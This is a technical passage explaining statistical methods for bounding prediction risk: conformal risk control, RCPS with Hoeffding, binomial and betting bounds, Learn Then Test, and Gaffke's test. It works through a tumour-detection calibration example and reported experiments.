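*Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (2023) proves that the long-run miss rate follows the same Beta distribution for any exchangeable sequence of cases that can continue indefinitely. Exchangeability alone is not enough when the sequence is finite, which is why the textbook by Angelopoulos and colleagues assumes independent draws. If an archive contains exactly ten images and the hospital calibrates on nine, only one image remains. Given the nine, the method either certainly misses the truth for the tenth or certainly does not, so the miss rate is 0 or 1.

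### Losses between 0 and 1

For a graded loss, such as the fraction of a tumour missed, no single distribution holds for every population. The argument about the ideal threshold still works if the risk falls continuously as the threshold rises. Let λ* now stand for the threshold at which the true risk is exactly α. Apart from borderline cases, CRC stops below λ*, and so exceeds the tolerance, exactly when the calibration losses at λ* already satisfy its rule:

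L₁(λ*) + … + Lₙ(λ*) ≤ (n+1)α − B

The expected value of the sum is nα. For the tolerance to be exceeded, the sum must therefore be at least B − α below its expectation. If σ is the standard deviation of one loss at λ*, the sum has standard deviation σ√n, and for large n the exceedance frequency is approximately

Φ(−(B − α) / (σ√n))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The fraction shrinks as n grows, so the frequency again approaches one half. How quickly it does so depends on how much the losses vary. With α = 0.1, B = 1 and σ = 0.02, the frequency is only about 8 per cent for 1,000 cases but 44 per cent for 100,000. The extra image with maximum loss that CRC adds gives useful protection when losses are nearly equal, until the calibration set becomes very large.

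Snell and Griffiths tested CRC on artificial data. For each case, they drew four random numbers between 0 and 1 and defined the loss at threshold λ as the share of the four that exceeded λ. The deployed risk is then exactly 1 − λ̂, so they needed no test set to measure it. They used ten calibration cases, set the tolerance at 0.4, and repeated the calibration 10,000 times.

CRC exceeded the tolerance in 20.92 per cent of the trials (95 per cent confidence interval 20.13 to 21.73). It requires the ten losses to sum to at most 11 × 0.4 − 1 = 3.4, so at most 13 of the 40 random numbers may exceed its threshold. The ideal threshold is 0.6, which each number exceeds with probability 0.4. CRC picks a lower threshold, and so exceeds the tolerance, when at most 13 of the numbers exceed 0.6. This should happen with probability P(Bin(40, 0.4) ≤ 13) = 21.1 per cent, which is inside the interval.

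By the same reasoning, the deployed risk follows Beta(14, 27), which has a mean of 0.341. Snell and Griffiths report a mean of 0.336. The difference is larger than their stated error of 0.0007 but too small to matter here.

The frequency of 21 per cent is well below one half because ten cases are so few. With B = 1, the imaginary worst case contributes 1/11, or about 0.09, to the CRC figure and so uses up nearly a quarter of the tolerance of 0.4. For larger calibration sets, the same calculation gives:

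| Calibration cases | Mean deployed risk | Standard deviation | Exceedance frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.341 | 0.073 | 21% |
| 100 | 0.394 | 0.024 | 40% |
| 1,000 | 0.399 | 0.008 | 47% |

With 1,000 cases of the same kind, nearly half of all calibrations would exceed the tolerance, though usually by less than 0.01, so 21 per cent is not typical of CRC.

Snell and Griffiths compared CRC with their own rule, which requires a probability of at least 95 per cent, given the observed losses, that the risk is within the tolerance. Under their rule, the risk exceeded the tolerance in 0.11 per cent of trials, although the target allowed 5 per cent. The mean risk was 0.176, less than half the tolerance. With ten cases, the rule was very safe but probably much more cautious than most users would want.

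### Measuring the frequency on real data

Their second experiment used MS-COCO, a set of photographs labelled with the kinds of object in them. The predictor returns a set of object labels, and the loss is the share of correct labels missing from that set. Snell and Griffiths made 10,000 random splits of the photographs, each with 1,000 for calibration and 3,952 for testing. They included RCPS, the high-probability method introduced earlier, with an upper confidence bound based on Hoeffding's inequality.

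| Method | Exceedance frequency | Average number of labels in the set |
|---|---|---|
| CRC | 43.76% | 2.93 |
| Snell and Griffiths' rule | 5.11% | 3.04 |
| RCPS with Hoeffding's bound | 0.0% | 3.57 |

Their rule reduced the exceedance frequency from 44 to 5 per cent with sets only about 4 per cent larger than CRC's. RCPS produced sets 22 per cent larger and never exceeded the tolerance in these trials, although it was allowed to do so 5 per cent of the time. This is evidence against Hoeffding's bound more than against RCPS, which can use other bounds.

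These frequencies only approximate how often the true deployed risk exceeds the tolerance. Nobody knows the true risk on photographs, so the experiment had to estimate it from the test images, and the error in that estimate widens the spread of the measured risks.

For losses of 0 and 1, we can calculate the extra spread. Calibration first draws a miss rate from the Beta distribution, and each of the m test cases is then a miss with that probability. The number of misses on the test set follows what statisticians call a beta-binomial distribution, as *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (2022) sets out. Angelopoulos and Bates give a formula that implies that a finite test set multiplies the variance of the measured miss rate by

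(n + m + 1) / m

With 999 calibration cases and 1,000 test cases, this factor is 2. The standard deviation is then 0.0134 for the measured miss rate and 0.0095 for the true miss rate.

In *Conformal prediction for full and sparse polynomial chaos expansions*, a study of fast approximations to slow computer simulations, Hatstatt, Zhu and Sudret (2026) treat the error from the test set as negligible once the set has a million cases. That threshold is cautious for a calibration set of ordinary size, since with 1,000 calibration cases, a test set of 100,000 adds only about 1 per cent to the variance.

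Test-set error can distort the exceedance frequency much more than the spread. A method whose true miss rate is 0.099 after every calibration never exceeds a tolerance of 0.1, but its measured miss rate on test sets of 1,000 cases would exceed 0.1 about 43 per cent of the time. If the true miss rate were 0.101 instead, the method would always exceed the tolerance, but the measured frequency would be only about 52 per cent. When the true risk is close to the tolerance, test-set error pushes the measured frequency towards one half.

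Snell and Griffiths' figures are less distorted, because their test sets were nearly four times as large as their calibration sets. If the risks are roughly normal and the variance formula carries over to graded losses, the test sets made the measured standard deviation about 12 per cent too large. Correcting for this lowers the frequency with which their rule exceeds the tolerance from 5.11 to about 3.4 per cent, below the target of 5. The frequency for CRC hardly changes, from 43.8 to 43.0 per cent, because its mean risk is very close to the tolerance.

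### Repeated splits of one pool

Ideally, each trial would use newly collected data. Researchers rarely have enough, so they repeatedly shuffle one pool of labelled cases and split it into calibration and test sets, as Angelopoulos and Bates recommend. These trials are not independent, because every split uses the same cases.

The two halves of a split also depend on each other. If the easy cases happen to land in the calibration set, the threshold comes out too low and the test set is left with the hard cases. Both raise the measured risk. A hard calibration set has the opposite effect. Part of the spread therefore comes from how the split divides the pool, and would not appear if the same thresholds were tested on a large, fixed population.

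When losses are either 0 or 1 and no scores tie, repeated splitting gives no information about the data. Shuffling makes every ordering of the scores equally likely, so the measured miss rates follow the beta-binomial distribution for any pool and any classifier. Angelopoulos and Bates therefore compare the measured rates with that distribution to find errors in the code. For graded losses, the spread of the results depends on the pool. With either kind of loss, shuffling makes the calibration and test cases exchangeable, so the experiment cannot show whether next year's patients will resemble this year's.

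Angelopoulos and colleagues used this design for the original CRC experiments in the 2022 paper. They calibrated predictors for four tasks and measured the risk over 1,000 random splits of each pool. Two of the tasks were polyps and MS-COCO. The other two were ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and Natural Questions, a set of questions with known answers. The ImageNet loss was the distance between the predicted and true categories in a tree of categories, divided by the depth of the tree. The Natural Questions loss was one minus the best word-overlap score between a proposed and a correct answer.

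The last column shows the measured standard deviation multiplied by √(m/(n+m)), which removes the test set's contribution to estimate the spread due to calibration alone.

| Task | Calibration / test cases | Tolerance | Mean measured risk | Measured standard deviation | Estimated standard deviation from calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polyps | 1,000 / 781 | 0.1 | 0.0987 | 0.0114 | 0.0075 |
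| MS-COCO | 4,000 / 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.0996 | 0.0052 | 0.0023 |
| ImageNet | 30,000 / 20,000 | 0.05 | 0.0499 | 0.0011 | 0.0007 |
| Natural Questions | 2,500 / 1,110 | 0.3 | 0.2996 | 0.0150 | 0.0083 |

All four means are just below the tolerance, as the theory predicts. Angelopoulos and colleagues report means and standard deviations but not exceedance frequencies. If the deployed risks are roughly normal, the estimates in the table imply frequencies between about 43 and 48 per cent. These are approximate because the means are so close to the tolerance that rounding in the last digit can change the result by a few percentage points.

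Exceeding the tolerance matters much more in the polyp task than on ImageNet. Under the same approximation, the polyp calibrations that exceed 0.1 have an average risk of about 0.106, and one calibration in twenty has a risk above 0.111. On ImageNet, the average excess is about 0.0005, which hardly anyone would notice. A hospital with 1,000 outlined images that could accept a risk of 0.11 but not 0.13 would have little reason to worry about the random draw of calibration images. If 0.1 were a strict limit, the hospital would have a nearly even chance of exceeding it.

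## How can the probability of exceeding the tolerance be bounded?

Nearly half of all CRC calibrations exceed the tolerance because CRC targets an average deployed risk almost equal to it. To exceed the tolerance in at most a fraction δ of calibrations, a method has to target a lower average risk. RCPS, the method of Bates and colleagues, determines how much lower using an upper confidence bound, a number computed from the calibration losses that is at or above the true risk with probability at least 1 − δ.

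### A bound at every threshold

RCPS computes such a bound, written R⁺(λ), at every threshold. It starts from the most cautious setting and lowers the threshold for as long as the bound stays below α:

λ̂ = the smallest λ such that R⁺(λ′) < α for every λ′ ≥ λ

The condition covers all higher thresholds because some bounds wobble as λ rises, even when the risk itself only falls.

The rule looks unsafe at first because each bound holds with probability 1 − δ only at its own threshold. With a thousand thresholds, there is a good chance that at least one bound is too low, and a procedure that searches for low bounds seems likely to select that threshold.

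Monotonicity removes this problem. Let λ* again be the threshold at which the true risk is α, and suppose that the risk falls continuously. If the calibration fails, so that R(λ̂) > α, then λ̂ is below λ*, because the risk never rises with the threshold. The search therefore passed through λ* on its way down, which it could do only if R⁺(λ*) < α. Since the true risk at λ* is α, the bound there was too low, which happens with probability at most δ.

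The threshold λ* depends on the population, not on the calibration set, so the guarantee holds if the bound holds at that one fixed threshold. Errors in the bound at other thresholds do not affect the guarantee, because the risk above λ* is within the tolerance and the search cannot go below λ* without passing through it.

Although calibration and future cases must be independent draws from one distribution, the model's training data may come from a different one.

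### Three ways to compute the bound

The simplest bound uses Hoeffding's inequality. For losses between 0 and 1, the mean of n independent losses falls short of the true risk by x or more with probability at most exp(−2nx²). Setting this equal to δ and solving for x gives

R⁺(λ) = R̂(λ) + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

where R̂(λ) is the mean calibration loss. At δ = 0.1 the margin is 0.034 for 1,000 cases and 0.107 for 100, whatever the losses look like. Bates and colleagues include this bound only as an illustration and recommend sharper ones.

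When every loss is 0 or 1, an exact calculation is possible. The number of misses at a fixed threshold follows the binomial distribution Bin(n, R(λ)). If the calibration set contains k misses, the Clopper–Pearson bound is the largest risk R for which P(Bin(n, R) ≤ k) is still at least δ. Under any higher risk, so few misses would be too unlikely. To run RCPS, one need not solve for R, because the bound is below α exactly when

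P(Bin(n, α) ≤ k) < δ

For graded losses, Bentkus's inequality gives nearly the same formula, except that the sum of the losses is rounded up and the probability is multiplied by e, about 2.72. Bates and colleagues take the smaller of this probability and the one from a tighter form of Hoeffding's inequality, and call the result the Hoeffding–Bentkus bound.

These bounds do not depend on how much the losses vary. If every image had a loss of exactly 0.05, a few dozen images ought to be convincing evidence that the risk is below 0.1, yet Hoeffding's bound would require 461. *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, 2020) derives a bound that adapts to the variance.

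Their idea is to test a claim by betting against it. Suppose the claim is that the risk at some threshold equals R. A statistician who suspects that the true risk is lower starts with a capital of 1 and bets on the calibration cases one after another. Before each case, the statistician picks a stake ν between 0 and 1, using only the losses seen so far. A loss of L then multiplies the capital by

1 − ν(L − R)

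so the capital grows when L is below R and shrinks when L is above it. If the claim is true, the expected factor is 1 and no strategy makes money on average. By Ville's inequality, which extends Markov's inequality to a whole sequence of bets, the capital then has probability at most δ of ever reaching 1/δ. At δ = 0.1, a statistician who multiplies the capital by ten has good grounds to reject the claim. Higher claims are easier to refute, and the upper confidence bound is the lowest one refuted.

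Take the claim R = 0.1 and a stake of 1. Each case with no loss multiplies the capital by 1.1, so 25 of them in a row bring it to 10.8. A complete miss multiplies it by 0.1, which wipes out about 24 such gains. Large stakes therefore suit losses that hardly vary, and small stakes suit losses that jump between 0 and 1. The version in RCPS sets

ν = min{1, √(2 ln(1/δ) / (n σ̂²))}

where σ̂² is an estimate of the variance from the earlier cases. When n is large, the margin above the mean loss comes to roughly σ√(2 ln(1/δ)/n), where σ is the standard deviation of the losses. Hoeffding's margin is the same expression with σ = 1/2, the largest standard deviation that a loss between 0 and 1 can have. *On the near-optimality of betting confidence sets for bounded means* (2023) notes that Hoeffding's interval is itself a special case of the betting construction.

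With constant losses of 0.05, the betting bound falls below 0.1 after 48 images. Real losses vary, and the spread of the polyp risks in the previous section implies a σ of about 0.24. That would make the betting margin about half of Hoeffding's. The next section covers Gaffke's bound, another option for graded losses.

### How many misses each rule allows

For losses of 0 and 1, each of these rules except the betting bound reduces to a maximum number of calibration misses, k. With α = δ = 0.1 and 1,000 cases, CRC requires (k + 1)/1,001 to be at most 0.1, so it allows 99 misses. The binomial bound allows 87, because P(Bin(1000, 0.1) ≤ 87) is 0.092, while for 88 it is 0.111. Hoeffding's bound requires k/1,000 to be below 0.1 − 0.0339, so it allows 66.

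If scores are continuous, the previous section's argument implies that a rule that allows k misses exceeds the tolerance with probability P(Bin(n, 0.1) ≤ k) and has a mean miss rate of (k + 1)/(n + 1).

| Rule | Misses allowed in 1,000 | Exceedance frequency | Mean miss rate | Misses allowed in 100 | Exceedance frequency | Mean miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRC | 99 | 48.5% | 0.100 | 9 | 45.1% | 0.099 |
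| RCPS, exact binomial | 87 | 9.2% | 0.088 | 5 | 5.8% | 0.059 |
| RCPS, Hoeffding–Bentkus | 82 | 3.0% | 0.083 | 4 | 2.4% | 0.050 |
| RCPS, Hoeffding | 66 | 0.01% | 0.067 | none | 0% | 0 |

With 100 cases, Hoeffding's margin of 0.107 is larger than the tolerance, so the method falls back on the safest setting even if the calibration set contains no misses. For the tumour model, that means marking the whole image. With 1,000 cases and Hoeffding's bound, the risk exceeds the tolerance in about one in 10,000 calibrations, although the user would accept one in ten. This explains why RCPS never exceeded its tolerance in the MS-COCO experiment but returned much larger label sets than CRC. The binomial bound uses most of the permitted failures, and its failure rate is below 10 per cent only because misses come in whole numbers.

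The betting bound has no single entry because it depends on the order of the cases. With a constant stake of 0.25 and 1,000 cases, the capital ends at 10.2 after 80 misses, which is just enough, and at 7.7 after 81, which is too little. For 0–1 losses, the betting bound is somewhat weaker than the exact binomial one. *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification* (2026) finds the same ranking in a simulation with 200 cases, a true risk of 0.1 and δ = 0.05, where the bounds averaged 0.143 (binomial), 0.156 (betting) and 0.187 (Hoeffding).

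Any rule with a high-probability guarantee needs a minimum number of calibration cases, however good the results. If the losses can be all-or-nothing and the true risk is just above α, a calibration set has no losses with probability close to (1 − α)ⁿ. Unless this probability is at most δ, the rule cannot accept a threshold even on perfect results. For the nine tumour images at a tolerance of 0.2, the probability is 0.134. CRC could choose λ̂ = 0.7 from those images, but with any valid bound at δ = 0.1 the hospital would have to return to λ = 1. To avoid that, it would need at least 11 images, all without loss. At a tolerance of 0.1, the minimum for a perfect calibration set is 9 cases with CRC, 22 with the binomial bound, 25 with the betting bound and 116 with Hoeffding's.

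The margins also shrink at different rates. *Three versions of risk-controlling prediction sets* reports, from a conversation with Angelopoulos, that the bounds in RCPS converge at a rate of 1/√n, while conformal methods are accurate to within about 1/n. With 1,000 calibration cases, CRC allows one miss fewer than the expected 100, and the binomial bound allows 13 fewer. With 100,000 cases, CRC still allows one fewer than the expected 10,000, and the binomial bound allows about 120 fewer. The binomial margin falls from 1.3 to 0.12 per cent of the calibration set. A better bound could not change the 1/√n rate, because the deployed risk itself varies between calibration sets by an amount that shrinks at that rate.

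### Choosing a bound in practice

Bates and colleagues compared the bounds on simulated losses, using between 100 and 10,000 cases and a million repetitions per setting. The betting bound was the tightest for every distribution of graded losses they tried, and it did about as well as Hoeffding–Bentkus for 0–1 losses. They recommend the exact binomial bound for 0–1 losses and the betting bound for all other losses.

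The textbook approximate bound adds a multiple of the estimated standard error to the mean loss, relying on the central limit theorem. Its margins are small, but in tests it often fell below the true risk when that risk was low. It can fail this way when misses are rare. If the true miss rate is 0.001, a calibration set of 1,000 cases has a 37 per cent chance of containing no misses. The estimated mean and standard error are then both zero, which makes the bound zero too.

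The approximation may still be the only usable option when the calibration set is very small. Bates and colleagues had 35 calibration cases in an experiment on predicted protein structures, and they call the exact bounds "hopelessly conservative" for a set of that size. They used the approximation, and it nearly kept the risk at the required level. This is weak evidence for other uses, because they had to simulate the true structures from the model's own predictions.

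They want a calibration set large enough for the bound to lie within 10 per cent of the true risk, and suggest about 1,000 cases for a tolerance of 0.1, a few thousand for 0.01 and about 10,000 for 0.001. The last two figures are reasonable for graded losses that do not vary too much but far too low for 0–1 losses. With 10,000 cases and a miss rate of 0.001, the expected number of misses is ten, and the binomial bound for ten misses is 0.00154, which is 54 per cent above the true rate. Getting within 10 per cent would take well over 100,000 cases.

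All these bounds need a known maximum loss. Bates and colleagues show that without one, or some other restriction on the distribution, a valid upper confidence bound must be infinite with probability at least 1 − δ. The distribution could always contain a very rare, enormous loss that the calibration set missed.

In applications, high-probability methods can keep the risk below its target, but they can also be too conservative. *Conformal Thinking* (2026) uses RCPS to decide when a language model may stop reasoning. Tuning by the plain mean often gave a test risk above the target, while the corrected version stayed below it across resampled calibration sets. *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (2026) tested several high-probability methods on systems that learn from the results of their own decisions. The baselines met the risk limit almost always, even for large δ,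 so allowing more failures barely improved performance. This is partly specific to that setting, where a few heavily weighted cases can dominate the estimate and reduce the effective sample size.

### Learn Then Test

Many useful measures do not fall steadily as the predictor becomes more cautious. Suppose a classifier answers only when its confidence is above a cut-off, and the risk is the error rate among its answers. If it answers ten questions and gets two wrong, the rate is 20 per cent. A stricter cut-off might remove four correct answers and leave both wrong ones, which raises the rate to 33 per cent. Precision, the share of marked items that are truly positive, also may not change steadily in one direction, so MAPIE uses CRC and RCPS for recall but Learn Then Test for precision.

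*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) treats calibration as a series of hypothesis tests. The user first fixes a finite list of settings λ₁, …, λ_N, each of which may be a single threshold or a combination of parameters. For each setting, the method tests the hypothesis that its risk exceeds α and computes a p-value, a number that falls at or below any level u with probability at most u if the hypothesis is true. A small p-value is therefore evidence that the setting's risk is at most α. For 0–1 losses with k misses, P(Bin(n, α) ≤ k) is a valid p-value, and for graded losses the paper uses the Hoeffding–Bentkus version.

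If 100 settings all have risks just above α, testing each at the 10 per cent level would wrongly certify up to ten of them on average. The method therefore corrects for the number of tests, so that the probability of certifying even one unsafe setting is at most δ. The user may then choose any certified setting, including the one that performs best on the same calibration data. If no setting is certified, the method returns no predictor.

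The Bonferroni correction tests each of the N settings at level δ/N. With 1,000 calibration cases, 100 settings and α = δ = 0.1, each test is at level 0.001 and allows at most 71 misses, compared with 87 for a single test at level 0.1. The correction is stricter than necessary because neighbouring settings have nearly the same losses and tend to pass or fail together.

Fixed-sequence testing avoids dividing δ among the settings. The user orders the settings before looking at the calibration data, tests each in turn at the full level δ, and stops at the first failure. The procedure can certify an unsafe setting only if the first unsafe setting in the order passes its test. Because the order is chosen before seeing the data, this is a single fixed test, and the setting passes it with probability at most δ.

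This argument is the RCPS proof with the first unsafe setting in place of λ*. On a finite grid, RCPS is a fixed-sequence test that starts at the most cautious threshold, so its guarantee still holds there even if the risk rises and falls along the grid. Performance is worse in that case, because the search stops at the first setting that fails the test and never reaches good settings beyond it. One remedy is to start from several points and divide δ among them. Another is to arrange the settings in a graph and, when a setting passes, divide its share of δ among its neighbours.

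One calibration can control several risks. A setting is unsafe if any of its risks exceeds its tolerance, so the setting's p-value is the largest of the p-values for the separate risks, with no further correction for the number of risks. Angelopoulos and colleagues tried this on an image classifier that had to reject unfamiliar images and return label sets for the rest. It could wrongly reject at most 5 per cent of familiar images and miss at most 1 per cent of the labels for those it accepted. They searched about a million pairs of thresholds with 8,000 calibration images. With δ = 0.1, the graph method violated the limits in 10 per cent of random splits, so testing many settings need not make the method too cautious.

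A system may also combine average and high-probability guarantees. *CARE* (2026) describes a safety layer for summaries of medical documents. It limits invented statements with CRC, which needs one threshold and gives an average guarantee. It limits omissions with Learn Then Test, which searches a two-dimensional grid and gives a high-probability guarantee. *Conformal Thinking* also has two thresholds, but sets them one after the other. It reports that this worked just as well in practice as testing all pairs, though it is less rigorous because the second threshold can push the first risk above its limit.

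Another approach uses a uniform bound, which lies above the true risk at all thresholds at once with probability 1 − δ. Any threshold where the bound is within the tolerance is then safe to choose, but this guarantee is stronger than calibration needs. In a simulation by Angelopoulos and colleagues with 5,000 cases and a tolerance of 0.2, both testing methods certified some settings, while the uniform bound certified none. In their analysis of false labels, the uniform bound remained very conservative until the calibration set had around 100,000 cases.

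The advantage of uniform bounds is that the user can look at the whole curve before choosing a threshold and its risk, whereas Learn Then Test requires the tolerance in advance. *Data-Adaptive Tradeoffs among Multiple Risks in Distribution-Free Prediction* (2024) develops uniform bounds for this purpose. This flexibility may be worth a more conservative bound to a hospital that does not know what tolerance is realistic until it sees how much healthy tissue each threshold marks.

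*Distribution-Free Selection of Low-Risk Oncology Patients for Survival Beyond a Time Horizon* (2025) compares three ways to choose a threshold for selecting cancer patients who are likely to survive past a given date. The first bounds the risk separately at each threshold and takes the most permissive one that passes, the second uses a uniform bound, and the third tests thresholds in a fixed order. The first is the least cautious, but if the risk is not monotone in the threshold, it does not protect against choosing a threshold that passes by chance.

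The choice of bound matters even more when there are many tests. *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification* considers a detector that answers only when confident, with 200 calibration cases and a correction for 200 possible cut-offs. The binomial bound can certify a tolerance of 0.1 once the detector has answered 73 cases without an error. Hoeffding's bound would require about 380 such cases, more than the calibration set contains, so even a perfect detector would fail the test.

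### The failing share and the single case

A high-probability guarantee does not limit the deployed risk in the share δ of calibrations that fail. This is why the mean risk could reach 0.19 in the earlier example with α = δ = 0.1. A user who also wants to keep the mean risk at or below 0.1 can run RCPS with α = δ = 0.05, which keeps it at or below 0.0975 if no loss exceeds 1. The hospital cannot tell from its calibration set whether its calibration failed, because an unusually easy set of images can produce the same low losses as a good predictor.

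The particular bounds behave much better than the guarantee requires. With the binomial rule and 1,000 cases, the calibrations that fail have an average miss rate of about 0.105, and only one calibration in 2,000 has a miss rate above 0.12. With CRC, one in 48 does. For graded losses, a similar argument works with Hoeffding's bound. If m is its margin, the deployed risk can exceed α + x only if the mean calibration loss, at the threshold where the true risk is α + x, falls short of that risk by more than m + x. This has probability at most

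exp(−2n(m + x)²)

With 1,000 cases and α = δ = 0.1, the risk therefore exceeds 0.12 in at most 0.3 per cent of calibrations. To make this calculation, a hospital needs to know which bound its software uses, as well as α and δ.

A smaller δ does not control how losses are spread over patients, because RCPS and Learn Then Test, as described here, still bound a mean over cases. Angelopoulos and colleagues warn that all the errors may fall in one group of cases, and that their guarantees cannot rule this out even for groups defined by race or sex.

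Defining the loss differently can help a little. In their polyp experiment, Bates and colleagues computed the missed fraction for each polyp separately and then averaged over the polyps in the image. If an image contains one polyp of 900 pixels and another of 100, missing the smaller one entirely gives a loss of 0.1 if the loss counts pixels and 0.5 if it averages over polyps. Averaging over polyps therefore gives a missed small polyp much more weight in the calibration, but the method still averages the losses over patients. *Foundations of Reliable Inference* (2026) instead uses the betting bound in OCE-RCPS, which replaces the mean over patients with one of the OCE measures introduced earlier.

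## What does the whole distribution of the risk add to its mean?

CRC and RCPS each reduce the calibration losses at a threshold to a single number and compare it with the tolerance. Snell and Griffiths showed that the CRC number is the mean of a probability distribution computable from the calibration losses alone. Their rule uses a high quantile of that distribution instead. They justified it by Bayesian reasoning, but a theorem from July 2026 shows that it also has the high-probability guarantee of RCPS. The theorem also limits how often CRC can exceed its tolerance.

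### A distribution built from the calibration losses

If we fix a threshold and sort the losses of all future cases from smallest to largest along a line of length 1, they form a rising curve. Its height at position 0.3 is the loss that 30 per cent of cases do not exceed. The deployed risk is the area under this curve.

The nine tumour images give nine points on the curve. We know the heights of these points, which are the calibration losses, but not their positions. Between two neighbouring points the curve cannot rise above the higher one, and after the last point it cannot rise above B. A staircase with these heights therefore never lies below the curve, and the area under the staircase is at least the deployed risk. Write ℓ₍₁₎ ≤ … ≤ ℓ₍ₙ₎ for the sorted losses, add B as ℓ₍ₙ₊₁₎, and let Uᵢ be the width of step i. The area is

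L⁺ = U₁ℓ₍₁₎ + U₂ℓ₍₂₎ + … + Uₙ₊₁ℓ₍ₙ₊₁₎

In the theory of tolerance regions, the widths are the population shares of the n + 1 pieces. If the losses are independent draws from a continuous distribution, the widths follow the uniform Dirichlet distribution, which makes every combination of nonnegative widths that add up to one equally likely. To simulate the widths, one draws n independent uniform random numbers between 0 and 1 and takes the gaps between neighboring values, including the gaps next to 0 and 1.

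Each width has a mean of 1/(n+1), so the mean of L⁺ is (ℓ₁ + … + ℓₙ + B)/(n+1), which is the CRC figure. CRC therefore picks the smallest threshold at which the mean of L⁺ is at most α. Snell and Griffiths instead pick the smallest threshold for which

P(L⁺ ≤ α) ≥ β

where the user chooses β, for example 0.95. The table applies both rules to the tumour images at a tolerance of 0.2.

| Threshold | Mean of L⁺ (CRC figure) | P(L⁺ ≤ 0.2) |
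|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.420 | 0.2% |
| 0.5 | 0.270 | 23.5% |
| 0.7 | 0.195 | 59.6% |
| 0.9 | 0.125 | 82.3% |
| 1 | 0.100 | 86.6% |

CRC stops at λ = 0.7, where the probability is only 60 per cent. With β = 0.8, the other rule continues to λ = 0.9. With β = 0.9, no threshold qualifies, not even λ = 1, so the hospital would have to mark the whole image, as it would with any other valid bound at δ = 0.1.

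The distribution of L⁺ also depends on how the losses are spread, not only on their mean. Suppose 1,000 calibration cases have a mean loss of 0.09 and the tolerance is 0.1. The CRC figure is 0.091 however the losses are distributed. If every case has a loss of exactly 0.09, the probability that L⁺ exceeds the tolerance is below 2 in 100,000. If 90 cases have a loss of 1 and the rest have a loss of 0, it is about 16 per cent. A rule with β = 0.9 would accept the threshold only in the first example, while CRC would accept it in both.

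### The astronaut's complaint

Snell and Griffiths present their rule as an alternative to frequentist statistics, in which a probability describes how often something happens over repeated draws of the data. They quote the physicist E. T. Jaynes's example of an astronaut about to leave for Mars, who wants to know how probable it is that this spacecraft will last. The astronaut would take little comfort in 95 per cent confidence about the average life of an imaginary population of similar spacecraft. They object that CRC's guarantee likewise averages over calibration sets that nobody collected.

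This is a fair criticism of the average guarantee, and the exceedance frequencies reported earlier support it. It is less convincing as a criticism of frequentist statistics, because RCPS is also a frequentist method and its guarantee concerns the risk after a single calibration. *Bridging Conformal Prediction and Scenario Optimization* (2026) calls this type of guarantee a "calibration-conditional certificate". The important difference for the hospital is between controlling the mean of the deployed risk and controlling a high quantile of it, and frequentist methods can do either.

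A Bayesian could point out that the 95 per cent in RCPS still describes a procedure. It is the share of calibration sets that turn out well, not the probability that this one did. But a probability for this particular set requires a prior, a distribution expressing what the user believed about the risk before seeing the data.

Snell and Griffiths try to avoid choosing a prior. They start from Bayesian quadrature, which estimates the area under a curve from a few known points. It puts a prior on possible curves, updates it on the points, and averages the areas. They then replace the unknown curve with the staircase, which removes the need for a prior on curves because no curve through the same points has a larger area. They conclude that, given the observed losses, the risk is at most α with probability at least P(L⁺ ≤ α) for every prior consistent with the data. *Weighted Bayesian Conformal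 Prediction* (2026) repeats this claim and describes the rule as controlling the risk at "credibility β".

The claim is too strong, because the uniform Dirichlet distribution describes the widths only before anyone sees the losses. Once the losses are known, beliefs about the widths should depend on the prior. Suppose a hospital was 99.9 per cent sure that its model misses 30 per cent of tumours entirely, and spread the remaining 0.1 per cent evenly over all possible miss rates. It then calibrates on nine images and finds no misses. Even at a miss rate of 0.3, this would happen 4 per cent of the time, so the hospital should hardly change its mind. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the miss rate is at most 0.2 is now about 0.2 per cent, whereas P(L⁺ ≤ 0.2) is 86.6 per cent.

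For losses of 0 and 1, L⁺ has an exact Bayesian meaning. If k of the n cases are misses, L⁺ follows the Beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k. Bayes' rule gives the same distribution for the risk R if the prior density is proportional to 1/(1 − R), which puts unlimited weight on risks near one. The claim therefore holds for many priors that are more optimistic, including one that treats all miss rates as equally likely. It fails for people with good reason to expect a bad model, who probably need a warning most.

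So the astronaut must assume something about spacecraft in general to get a probability about this one. But P(L⁺ ≤ α) is useful even without a Bayesian justification, because the rule based on it is a valid frequentist test.

### The same rule as a test from 2005

In 2005 the statistician Norbert Gaffke, in *Three test statistics for a nonparametric one-sided hypothesis on the mean*, proposed a way to test whether nonnegative random variables have a mean of at most 1. Given observations X₁, …, Xₙ, one adds a zero to the sample and averages the n + 1 values with uniform Dirichlet weights D₀, …, Dₙ, where D₀ belongs to the added zero. The p-value is the probability that the weighted average is at most 1:

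K = P(D₁X₁ + … + DₙXₙ ≤ 1)

Large observations make K small, which is evidence that the mean is above 1. With a single observation, K is the smaller of 1/X and 1, and the test is Markov's inequality.

To apply the test to a calibration set, replace each loss ℓᵢ with

Xᵢ = (B − ℓᵢ) / (B − α)

This is never negative, because no loss exceeds B. It equals 1 when the loss equals the tolerance, and its mean is at most 1 exactly when the risk is at least α. Multiplying the inequality inside K by B − α gives

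D₁(B − ℓ₁) + … + Dₙ(B − ℓₙ) ≤ B − α

The weights add up to one, so the left-hand side is B minus the sum D₀B + D₁ℓ₁ + … + Dₙℓₙ. That sum is the average of the losses and B with uniform Dirichlet weights, so it has the same distribution as L⁺. Sorting the losses makes no difference, because all the weights are alike. The inequality therefore becomes L⁺ ≥ α, and K = P(L⁺ ≥ α). The condition P(L⁺ ≤ α) ≥ β is equivalent to K ≤ 1 − β, so Snell and Griffiths' rule accepts a threshold exactly when Gaffke's test, at level δ = 1 − β, rejects the hypothesis that the risk is at least α.

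Gaffke conjectured that K is a valid p-value for every sample size, but proved it only for two observations and checked it numerically for up to fifteen, according to Fu, Han and colleagues (2026) in *Sharp small-deviation inequalities for sums of independent nonnegative random variables*. Learned-Miller and Thomas (2019), in *A New Confidence Interval for the Mean of a Bounded Random Variable*, derived the same bound from the staircase construction and made the same conjecture before learning of Gaffke's work. So when Snell and Griffiths published their rule in 2025, its frequentist guarantee for graded losses was still unproved.

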